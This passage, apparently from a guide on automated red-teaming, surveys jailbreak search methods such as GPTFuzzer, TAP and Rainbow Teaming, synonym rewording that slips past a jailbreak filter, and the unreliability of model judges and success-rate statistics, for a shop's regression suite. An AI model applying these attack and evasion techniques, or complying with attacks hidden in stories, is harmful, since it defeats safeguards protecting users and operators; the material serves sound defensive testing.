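GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a placeholder for a forbidden question. In every round, the program picks a template and has ChatGPT rewrite it in one of five ways, such as shortening it or merging it with another. If the new template jailbreaks the target model, the program adds it to the pool, where it can be picked in later rounds; otherwise the program discards it.

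Random picking wastes runs on hopeless templates, but always picking the most successful one neglects the rest. A common compromise picks the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the weight of exploration. With c = 0.5 and N = 100, a template that averages 0.3 after 20 picks gets 0.63. One that averages 0.1 after a single pick gets 1.17, and the program picks it because one trial is so little evidence.

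The formula can still keep choosing an early success and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree, sometimes picked an ancestor over its newest descendant, and lowered the reward for long lines of descent. They gave each selection method 50,000 queries to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best template from the family-tree method worked on 60 of 100 questions and the best from the formula alone worked on 55, a difference that could be due to chance. The best template from random selection worked on 37, and the best human-written template worked on 20.

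A search for a single goal takes far fewer queries, though the number depends on the starting templates. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries for each of 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed. Starting from all 77 templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 43 questions, with an average of 178 queries. Starting from only the five best, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22. Starting from templates that had never worked on this model, it still succeeded on 21, with an average of 359. The shop therefore has a reason to keep old seeds that the assistant now refuses, though it should first try the ones that still sometimes work.

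Yu and colleagues also compared their search with rewriting templates without feedback. Five such rewrites of the best human-written template together succeeded on fewer than 20% of the questions against the Llama 2 models. GPTFuzzer's five best templates succeeded on around 80% against the largest of these models, which was not used in the search. The comparison favors feedback because the search had used 80,000 queries, while the rewriting method had only five attempts per question.

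The pool is limited by the human-written templates it starts from. Yu and colleagues admit that new templates often share expressions and structure with these, and that new kinds of attack rarely emerge. They also never rewrite the forbidden question itself, so a simple keyword filter could catch it.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that addresses this narrowing. The method mutates seeds from six threat categories and keeps a variant if it scores higher or adds something new. The final set must reach minimum levels of diversity and coverage, where coverage is the share of categories in which at least one variant scores above a threshold. With the same budget, the method found 47 confirmed weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, compared with 12 for human experts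 and 18 for fixed templates. When Wei and colleagues removed the diversity requirement, the search ended up repeating a few templates. These results come from one model, but the coverage rule is easy to copy. For example, the shop's team could keep a search running until it had tried both the chat and the product reviews.

### Tree search with pruning

An earlier method called PAIR repeatedly refines one prompt in a single chain. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends it with TAP, which lets the chain branch. In each round, an attacker model uses the earlier attempts to write several variations of every surviving prompt. A second model, the evaluator, removes variations that no longer pursue the goal before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers to the rest, and the best prompts go on to the next round. TAP stops at the first success.

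*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), a successor that adds personas, writes the selection rule as

S_{t+1} = TopK_W(P_valid; r).

Here P_valid is the set of variations still directed at the goal, r is a score from 0 to 10, and the W highest-scoring variations form the next round's set, S_{t+1}. If the shop's team keeps five variants and has the generator write four variations of each, a round takes at most 20 runs of the assistant.

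Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately. TAP succeeded for 84% of the goals against GPT-4 Turbo, but for only 48% when the attacker wrote a single variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search needed almost twice as many queries. Against GPT-4, the full method succeeded for 90% of the goals with an average of 28.8 queries per goal, while the best earlier method succeeded for 60% with 37.7.

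Removing variants that have lost the original goal is particularly useful in regression testing, because a pass on an invalid variant is worthless. The scoring is harder to transfer. A reply that reveals part of a forbidden answer can earn a middling score, but the shop's refund tool either writes to the ledger or doesn't. A model that grades the accompanying chat may give higher scores to variants that make the assistant sound helpful without bringing it closer to issuing a refund.

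Later work extends the tree to whole conversations. *RedTWIZ* (2025) sorts responses into a few outcome classes, uses each response's class to choose the next attack strategy, and cuts weak branches so more runs go to promising ones. For the shop, this would cover an attacker who first chats about kettles and asks for the instructions three messages later.

### An archive with a cell for each kind of attack

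The designs so far tend to concentrate on the kinds of attack that already work. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) forces the search to spread out by storing prompts in a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles, such as slang or role play. Each cell holds only the most effective prompt found for that combination.

In each round, the program picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell to adapt it to, preferably one whose current prompt is weak. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer in that cell. The judge compares the answers several times,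 swapping their order to reduce its influence on the result.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B succeeded. Without the similarity check, the share rose to 99%, but the prompts became far more alike. A team that judged its generator by success rate alone would remove the check and get a worse test suite.

The 92% also depended on the freedom to choose goals. When Samvelyan and colleagues prescribed 100 harmful behaviours and generated ten prompts for each, one classifier counted only 8 successes among the 1,000 prompts, covering 7 behaviours. A less strict classifier counted 66, covering 41 behaviours. The count was still higher than for PAIR, but this setting is closer to regression testing, where the seed fixes the goal. The shop's team could likewise fix the audit seed's goal and use a grid of languages and tones.

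The search takes a lot of computation. Each round needs seven model calls, four of them for the judge, and in most of the experiments each call handles a batch of 16 prompts. The full 2,000 rounds therefore run the target up to 32,000 times. The search is also limited to what the grid covers, so if the grid has no row for PDF files, the search leaves them out.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. It keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold and replaces the repeated comparisons with a single score from a judge model. Against Ministral 8B it collected 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. It was faster than the original method on two of the four models tested and slower on the other two. A collection this large is useful as training data, but a regression suite reruns every stored prompt, so the shop's team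 would still have to choose a few per cell.

### Generators trained by reinforcement learning

A search starts afresh for each goal, whereas reinforcement learning changes the generator by rewarding successful attacks, which makes similar outputs more likely in future. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker model, DialTree, on branching conversations with a target. The method cuts branches that are badly formatted or have drifted from the goal. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection, whereas TAP keeps the top scorers. A safety classifier decides which conversations count as successful jailbreaks and earn a reward.

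Once trained, such a generator can produce attacks for new goals without another long search. But it learns from the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. If a few patterns earn most of the reward, training can also make the generator repeat them. It also learns the weaknesses of the particular target it was trained against. For 40 seeds and one assistant, the shop would probably do better with a tree search or a scored history, which need no training and can use any current model as the generator.

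### Why the winner may only be lucky

A search that ranks variants by a few trials puts lucky ones at the top. Suppose 50 variants of the audit seed each truly succeed in 20% of runs, and each gets five trials. The probability that a given variant succeeds at least three times is

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The probability that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

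So the search will almost certainly report at least one variant with a success rate of 60% or more, and on average about three, even though no variant has a true success rate that high.

Maatphor's weakest result could have arisen this way. In the misinformation task with the string search, the best variant scored 60% and the second best 40%, which would be unsurprising even if every variant had a true success rate of 15%. Reading the outputs by hand corrects the judge's mistakes but still leaves only five trials per variant. The fraud result is much harder to attribute to luck, because a variant with a true success rate of 20% has a probability of only 0.0003 of succeeding in all five trials, and Maatphor found several variants with perfect scores.

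Stopping at the first success has a similar effect. If the team tries 30 variants once each, and each has a true success rate of 5%, there is a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. The team should treat that success as a real leak. But if the team stores the variant and replays it only once after the next update, the replay will probably miss the leak.

Winners therefore need new trials before they enter the suite, and only these trials should count towards the stored success rate. With 20 new trials, a variant whose true rate is 20% has about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding at least 12 times. For three finalists per seed, this adds 60 runs to Maatphor's 250. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which searches for attacks on models that also process images, similarly scores each strategy on 50 randomly chosen test queries during the search, then evaluates every strategy on the queries it hasn't yet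 used. Dang and colleagues tried keeping the prompt with the median score in each cell, which is less likely than the top scorer to have been selected by luck.

Unless the team runs new trials of the selected variants, an unchanged assistant will appear to improve. In the example with 50 variants, those with at least three successes have an average success rate of 62% during the search. When the team reruns them on the next version, the rate falls to about 20%, and the team may credit the update for the drop. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) likewise warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and they recommend a series of runs.

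Repeating the trials doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their comparisons with the score of a safety classifier, Llama Guard. The search then produced prompts that were more successful than before according to Llama Guard, but less successful according to GPT-4. It had found answers that Llama Guard wrongly classified as unsafe. In their cybersecurity experiments, the automatic judge accepted every prompt in the final archives, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%. The new trials should therefore use a different judge from the search, or a person should read the responses.

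### Why variants found by search fit one version best

Even a variant that succeeds reliably is fitted to the version on which the search found it. At every step, the program kept wordings that worked on that version and dropped the rest, including some that might have worked on another. After dozens of steps, the surviving text may depend on a detail of that version, such as a word missing from the filter's list. An update that changes this detail stops the variant without making the assistant safer in general.

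Samvelyan and colleagues measured how well their prompts carried over to other models. On average, the prompts succeeded half as often on other models as on the original target, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found on Mistral 7B worked 96% of the time there and 1% of the time on Llama 2 7B, while those found on Llama 2 worked 95% of the time there and 64% of the time on Mistral. Two versions of one application may well have more weaknesses in common than different models do.

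Another experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues more closely resembles an update. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on 300 prompts from three other archives, which the same search had found using the model before this training. GPT-4 judged that the success rate of these prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts it found succeeded. The training helped, but testing with only the stored prompts would have greatly overstated its effect.

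The shop's team can still save the successful variants unchanged and rerun them, because a success on a later version shows that an old weakness has returned. Each variant's record should include the version searched, the search scores and the results of the new trials. Comparisons between two versions also have to account for the variants having been selected on only one of them. After an important change, the team needs to run a new search against the new version, since a real attacker would adapt to it too.

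The new search can start from the stored successful variants. GPTFuzzer's results with its five best templates suggest that this could save many runs, but the new variants would then descend from a few old successes, so part of the budget should go to a search that restarts from the original 40 seeds.

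## Checking the variants and judging the responses

A test of one variant can go wrong in two ways. The variant may have lost the seed's goal, so a harmless reply counts as a successful defence. If the variant is a real attack, the judge may still misclassify the response, either missing a successful attack or reporting one that didn't happen. Both errors are common, and together they explain why Moshood and colleagues could confirm so few of the successful attacks their automatic judges reported.

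Repeated runs correct neither error, so the team has to check the variants and the judge separately.

### Checking that a variant still pursues the goal

The most reliable check is to have a person read the seed's goal and then the variant, and decide whether an assistant that did what the variant asks would reach the goal. At a minute per text, checking the shop's 400 variants takes just under seven hours. The team checks frozen variants only once, but fresh variants appear with every test run, so the team can probably read only a sample of them. If 64 of 80 randomly chosen variants are valid, the share of valid variants among all 400 is probably between 72% and 88%. The invalid variants that nobody read stay in the suite.

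A random sample can also miss a rewriting method that often produces invalid variants. The suite has 40 typo variants, but a random sample of 80 variants will include only about eight of them. Even if all eight are valid, as many as 11 of the 40 could be invalid, because a sample of eight would miss all 11 about once in 18 tries. Reading a fixed number from each method is safer. The readers also shouldn't know which variants caused a leak, because knowing this makes a borderline text look more like an attack.

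A program can do part of this work by checking entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts that entail each other have the same meaning. An attack is a command, which can't be true or false, so the program first turns it into a statement about what the sender wants. For the audit seed, this could be "The sender wants the assistant to output all of its instructions." A language model then checks whether the seed's statement and the variant's statement entail each other. If it checked only whether the seed entails the variant, a variant that asks for just the first sentence of the instructions would pass, because a sender who wants all the instructions also wants the first sentence, even though the secret string may come later.

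Two-way entailment rejects valid attacks if the program compares the complete texts. For example, a variant that puts the demand in a story adds characters and events that the seed doesn't entail. The program can avoid this by having a model state what the sender of each text wants and comparing only those statements, but the model may attribute the seed's goal to a variant that has lost it.

Embeddings, which Maatphor used to compare responses, are a cheaper way to compare variants with their seed. The program accepts a variant if its list of numbers is close enough to the seed's. The usual measure for two lists a and b is cosine similarity,

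s(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This reflects topic and phrasing more than the demand itself. The audit seed and its harmless counterpart both ask the assistant to repeat a text, so the counterpart may score closer to the seed than a Tamil translation of the attack does. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, ran into this problem with a defence that compares messages with stored jailbreak prompts. It wrongly flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts. One of these asked for a one-day itinerary for Rome, and the stored prompt that it resembled was another request for a travel itinerary.

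Combining a similarity threshold with the near-duplicate filter may also leave only mild rewordings, because the threshold removes variants that are too different from the seed and the filter removes those that share too many words with it. The team can avoid this by using the similarity score to decide which variants a person reads first, rather than to delete any automatically.

The fourth check is a control run. The team runs every variant on a copy of the application without its defences, in this case the filter and the rule about the secret string. If the copy leaks the string, the variant can at least produce the forbidden outcome. Salem and colleagues similarly loosened the protections until a seed worked, to collect examples of successful responses.

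A failure in the control run is much weaker evidence, because a valid variant has to pursue the goal but need not reach it. The copy may refuse because it still has the model's own safety training. It may not understand Tamil, or the attack may work only some of the time. If a valid variant succeeds on the copy with probability 0.3, it fails all of five runs with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so a team that required one success would discard about one in six such variants. The remaining suite would consist mainly of strong attacks, and its attack success rate would rise although the assistant hadn't changed. The next model might also understand Tamil better, and the team would have deleted the variants that could reveal this.

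The control run can also accept harmless texts. Without the rule, the copy may recite the secret string to a customer who only asks about the wording of its refund instructions. It therefore makes sense to keep every variant that a human reader accepts and to store the control result with it.

### False alarms in LLMorph's 561,000 tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give the full account of the LLMorph experiment in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, including how rewriting and judging go wrong. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations, and catalogued 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of these and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a supplied text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people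 or things. They drew 1,000 examples for each task from existing datasets.

The violation rate averaged 18%, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%. The task behind the entailment check, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had a violation rate of 17%. In one case, GPT-4 changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" after a paraphrase.

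For the hand check, Cho and colleagues took up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, and about 62% proved genuine. Their article gives the sample size as 967 in one place and 937 in another. Three violations from each of the 324 combinations would make 972, so 967 is probably correct. Because a relation with a handful of violations counted as much as one with thousands, the 62% describes the average combination and may not hold for all violations together.

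Altered inputs were the most common cause of the false alarms. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", so nobody could be expected to answer the resulting question about Chile. Some other changes were too small to call for a different answer, even though the relation being tested required one.

The remaining false alarms came mostly from comparing outputs. LLMorph compared free-text answers using an embedding model with a similarity threshold of 0.8 and a dissimilarity threshold of 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these values on preliminary data to keep 75% of the real faults. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison treated two answers meaning "unknown" as different. In naming relations, 24% arose because two different answers were both right. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles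 I. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another caused no such problems, because the model had to choose among three fixed labels.

Cho and colleagues also reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. Of the false alarms that came from altered inputs, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults and at most 11% of the false alarms from output comparison. A failure that recurs every time may therefore come from a broken variant rather than a real fault.

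Because the examples had known correct answers, Cho and colleagues could also see what the metamorphic tests added. In about 11% of all tests, LLMorph flagged a fault although the model had answered the original question correctly. Some of these cases must be false alarms. In the rest, the fault probably lies in the answer to the altered question, which a test of the original alone would have missed. The shop's equivalent is a seed that the assistant refuses and a variant that gets through. In another 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both questions. The shop's attack tests avoid this problem because they check for the forbidden outcome instead of comparing two responses.

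The percentages don't apply to the shop, because the models date from 2023 and 2024, none of the tasks involves attacks, and Hermes 2 rewrote inputs for an experiment that also tested it. The two causes of error do apply, but a broken input causes a false pass in an attack test, whereas in LLMorph it caused a false failure. Someone would eventually investigate a false failure, but not a false pass.

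### Rewording that escapes a filter but weakens the attack

Even a variant that keeps its goal can become less effective, especially if the generator is optimized only to get past a filter. Chang and colleagues tested this with GuardrailAgent, which first compares a message with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, it then compares the message with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. They took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small older model, and had GPT-4o-mini replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as a prompt's similarity score fell below the first check's threshold.

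Of the 1,440 reworded prompts, 232 escaped the lookup, 48 also passed the second check, and 20 (1.4%) jailbroke the model. The original prompts did better, with 6.9% passing both checks and 4.9% succeeding. About 71% of the originals that passed both checks succeeded, compared with 42% of the reworded prompts that did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording damaged features that had made the prompts effective. Their counts don't separate prompts that lost their original goal from those that kept it but no longer worked on the model.

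The program optimised the prompts only against the lookup. An attacker who also checked whether each version still worked would probably get better results. The experiment's main lesson for the shop is that a variant that passes the filter isn't necessarily a success. A synonym version of the audit seed may pass the phrase filter because the rewording removed the request for secret information.

### Ways to judge a response

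| Judge | What it examines | Success it can miss | False alarm it can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| String search | The reply | The string given away as a riddle | A refusal that contains a listed phrase |
| Check of tool calls | Calls that the model sends, with their details | Harm without a tool, such as a binding promise in the chat | A harmless call that the program mistakes for the forbidden one |
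| Check of stored state | The ledger before and after the test | A refund that takes effect after the check | An entry left over from an earlier test |
| Embedding comparison | The reply's distance from reference replies | A success worded like a normal answer | A harmless reply in an unusual form |
| One model judge | The reply and a description of the forbidden outcome | Compliance inside a story | A refusal that discusses the request in detail |
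| Panel of model judges | The verdicts of several models | A success that most of the judges misread | A reply that misleads most of the judges |

For the refund seeds, a program can check the results without interpreting any language. It can log every call to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount, and compare the dummy ledger before and after the test. It should keep both results, because a call shows that the attack deceived the model, while a new ledger entry shows that the whole application let the refund through. If the tool rejects a refund for exceeding the purchase price, the log contains a call but the ledger stays the same. The application has passed, but only because of a limit in the tool that a later version may lack. The program also has to restore the ledger after every test, or one variant's refund will count as the next one's success.

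The secret string also allows a nearly exact check. Searching for refusal phrases would work poorly instead, because an assistant can apologise and then comply. Comparing embeddings suits goals about style, but Salem and colleagues found that it could misclassify a response that merely announced a summary as a successful attack.

Some attacks can succeed without producing a string or ledger entry that a test can check. If a seed tries to make the assistant insult other customers, for example, a person or a model has to judge whether each response contains an insult. For more than a few hundred responses, the judge is usually a language model, which is given the forbidden outcome and the response and outputs whether the attack succeeded.

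### How often model judges misread attacks

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 model responses to harmful requests. One judge was a classifier that the makers of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, had trained for this purpose. The other three were small general models with short instructions. Gao reports each judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really were harmful, and its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flagged. The last column follows from these figures:

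| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same responses therefore ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. High precision doesn't help much if the judge flags almost nothing. Gao didn't tune the instructions, and the general models are small even by 2025 standards, so a stronger model with a better description of the forbidden outcome would probably come closer to the human labels.

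Gao also added harmless framing to the harmful responses without changing their content. Each of the general models then reversed at least 57% of its correct detections, while the classifier reversed 3.4%. Two people read 80 of the reversed cases and agreed on 75. Gao settled the other five and found that all 80 responses still contained the harmful content. In two of those five, the framing had also misled one of the readers.

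This is a particular problem for variants, because the form of an attack affects the form of the response. An assistant that receives a request within a story often answers within the story. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, measured the problem on reworded attacks by combining 100 harmful requests with nine known forms of attack, including fictional framing, claimed authority and the past tense. Eight judges sorted the same 900 responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. When judging responses from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 1.0% as compliance and gpt-oss-20b labelled 24.8%.

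Llama 3.1 8B judged 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B and found no cases of compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them. Agreement was that high because the reference judge classed 72% of the responses as refusals, which are easy to recognise. The reference judge also found 128 cases of compliance. Llama classed 96 of these as evasion and 32 as refusal, so a team that chose Llama for its overall agreement would have concluded that none of the 900 attacks worked.

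The size of the error depended on how the attack was worded. When requests had a fictional frame, the reference judge found that Qwen2.5-7B complied in 26 responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised none of them, and gpt-oss-20b recognised all 26. If the shop's team used one of the two weaker judges, it might decide that role play never works and drop it from the generator.

Bin Safi proposes a check that takes no extra effort: counting how many responses the judge puts in each class. If the judge labels 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance, someone should read the evasions. The study's reference judge also makes mistakes. On a small sample of the Qwen responses, human labels implied a compliance rate of 27%, while the reference judge's labels implied 16.5%. All the judges had to answer in one word, and Bin Safi didn't test classifiers trained for the task or judges told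 to reason first.

Unclear definitions can shift the result as much as a weak judge can. Bin Safi made three decisions after the first labelling that, for one judge, raised the share of responses not counted as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the text was the same. One decision concerned replies that explain how to prevent the harm. The shop's team will face similar cases, such as a reply containing half of the secret string, and should decide how to label them before anyone sees the results.

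*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for judges. People labeled 6,642 responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. The responses came from five kinds of attack, including random character edits and automatic rewriting by a model. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the average accuracy of four other judges was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

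Schwinn and colleagues labelled only the responses that one judge had flagged, so these figures measure how well other judges sort those cases. The figures don't mean that judges are right only half the time on a complete test run, because most responses in a typical run are plain refusals, which judges handle well. The figures are still important because the attack success rate depends largely on the flagged cases in a suite where few attacks succeed.

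The evidence is thinner for translated attacks. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 150 of 300 responses to prompts in ten languages as unsafe, and human reviewers marked 136. The totals are close, but errors in both directions could have cancelled out. Language also affected how often the judges gave a usable verdict. On a larger set, GPT-4o labelled 94 of 311 responses to Swahili prompts "invalid", but none of 314 in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 71 of 315 invalid in Swahili and none in English. If the shop's team leaves such responses out of its Tamil results, the rate will cover only the replies that the judge could classify.

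A panel of judges helps against occasional random errors, but not against errors that most of the judges share. If three judges each made a mistake in 10% of cases and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be wrong in only 2.8%. Schwinn and colleagues found that the mistakes aren't independent. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and when all the other judges had misread a response, the remaining judge usually did too. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear relation to the human ratings either. Disagreements within a panel show which responses a person should read, but unanimity doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

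### Correcting the attack success rate

If the team knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the total without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Suppose it uses one model judge for all its seeds. Human reviewers found 320 of the 400 variants valid, and the judge flags the responses to 24 of those 320. The observed attack success rate is 24/320 = 7.5%. Dividing by 400 would lower this to 6% by counting the 80 invalid variants as attacks the assistant withstood.

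Let θ be the true rate and p the observed one. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and its specificity q₀ is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged responses consist of detected successes and false alarms, so on average

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimates based on imperfect tests. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the shop's corrected rate is

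(0.075 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.88 = 6.25%.

That is 20 successful attacks among the 320 variants. The judge detects 18 of them, misses two, and wrongly flags 6 of the 300 failed attacks, so it flags 24 variants in total. The 6% from the wrong denominator is close to the corrected rate only by coincidence, because the invalid variants lower the rate and the false alarms raise it. Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, which here gives 7.5% × 18/24 ≈ 5.6%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the two missed successes.

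With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one in six and too low when it is above that. Most attacks on a reasonably defended application fail, so the judge has more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a success. Even with a specificity of 0.98, a quarter of the shop's flagged responses are false alarms.

The team has to estimate both values from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for it. If the judge was right on 45 of 50 labelled successes and 49 of 50 labelled failures, the 95% interval for the shop's true rate runs from 0% to about 11%. Labelling 150 failures instead of 50, with the same specificity, narrows it to roughly 2% to 11%. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about ten labelled responses of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels according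 to the observed rate and the judge's errors. For the shop, most of the remaining labels would go to failures. The interval treats the 320 results as independent, but variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

For a suite of this size, people could read all 320 responses. If they found 20 successes, the interval would be about 4% to 9.5%, narrower than either of the corrected ones. The correction becomes worthwhile when the same judge scores thousands of responses, such as when the team runs every variant 20 times. In either case, someone should read all the flagged responses, since there are few of them and each may be a real leak. Reading a sample of the others is much less productive, because a random 50 of the 296 unflagged responses would have only a 31% chance of including either of the two missed successes.

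Labelled examples of successful attacks are hard to collect from an assistant that rarely fails. The control run can supply them, because the undefended copy leaks the string more often. But its leaks may be more obvious than the defended assistant's, and if they are easier to recognise, a judge tested on them will appear more sensitive than it is.

The correction can also give a negative estimate when the observed rate is very low. If the judge flags 5 of 320 responses, the rate is 1.6%, which is below the 2% expected from false alarms on failed attacks alone. The team would then report an estimate of zero, but the five responses may still include a real leak.

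The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the test responses as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that any mismatch is multiplied by 1/J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 is the denominator of the formula. For the shop's judge, J is 0.88, so the effect is small. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's study, J is about 0.16, which multiplies the mismatch by about six.

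The same paper warns that using one set of labelled responses for two models can bias the comparison between them. Suppose the shop's new model leaks the string as often as the old one, in 6.25% of cases, but more often inside a story, where the judge tends to miss it. The judge's sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.60, and the observed rate falls from 7.5% to 5.6%. If the team corrects the observed rate with the old sensitivity, it gets 4.1% and wrongly reports that the update has made the assistant safer. To prevent this, people have to label responses from both versions.

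## Measuring what the variants add to a fixed suite

Once the shop's team has checked its variants and its judge, it can ask whether the 320 valid variants reveal anything that the 40 seeds don't. It can't tell this from the number of variants. If the filter blocked all ten variants of the audit seed because each contained the same phrase, the ten passes would be evidence about only one rule, and a hundred more variants with that phrase would add no new evidence.

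Other measures are more informative, but each can hide something:

| Measure | What the team counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal coverage | Goals with at least one valid variant | Goals tested through only one entry point |
| Entry-point coverage | Entry points with at least one valid variant | Texts that the application dropped before they reached the model |
| Defence coverage | Defences that at least one variant reached | A defence that faced only one weak attack |
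| Average pairwise distance | How much two variants differ on average | How many different texts there are |
| Vendi score | The effective number of different variants | Texts that differ but aren't attacks |
| Failures found only by variants | Kinds of failure that no seed exposed | Extra runs that the variants received, and how serious each failure is |

### Coverage of goals, entry points and defences

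Coverage is the share of a list that at least one valid test reaches, so it depends on what the team lists. Suppose 18 of the shop's 24 chat seeds are meant to obtain the secret string, while the other 6 and all 16 document seeds are meant to obtain a refund. The suite then covers both goals and both entry points, but only three of the four combinations, because no review or help page contains a request for the secret string. Variants keep their seed's goal, and the generator also keeps the entry point, so even 4,000 variants would cover the same three combinations.

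Public test suites have similar gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) placed three of them on a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents, have 1,054 and 629 cases. Together the three suites cover at most six combinations, and no two cover the same one. All 18 of HarmBench's attack methods target a model's safety rules.

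*AutoRedClaw* (2026), which presents a generator of attacks on agents, shows how much the choice of list affects measured coverage. The first 500 successful attacks covered all 9 kinds of risk and all 12 attack strategies, so a report that listed risks and strategies separately would have shown full coverage. But attacks from the agent's external environment covered only a little over 65 of the 108 possible combinations of risk and strategy.

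Defences need a separate list because one defence can block attacks before they reach the others. Suppose 192 of the shop's 320 valid variants enter through the chat, and the filter blocks 150 of them. Those 150 runs test only the filter, and the other 42 reach the model. The team can rerun the blocked variants with the filter off to see whether the model would refuse them on its own.

Full coverage may mean only one clumsy attack per combination, so the team should also report the number of valid variants and the attack success rate for each. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise recommends reporting coverage alongside the attack success rate. It cites an experiment in which developers trained a model on generated attacks that clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A narrow set of attacks can thus mislead developers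 who use it to improve their defences.

### Diversity of wording and meaning

Coverage doesn't distinguish ten different variants from ten near-copies in the same combination. Diversity measures do, by comparing the texts. The simplest is the average distance over all pairs,

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over i < j,

where n is the number of texts and d can be the Jaccard distance for wording or a distance between embeddings for meaning.

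Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted an alternative from ecology, where researchers convert a population's mix of species into an effective number of species. The calculation starts with a similarity between every two texts, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. These values form an n × n matrix K. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

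VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If a set contains only copies of a few unrelated texts, the nonzero eigenvalues are each text's share of the set. For example, a set with five copies each of two unrelated texts has nonzero eigenvalues of 1/2 and 1/2, and a score of 2.

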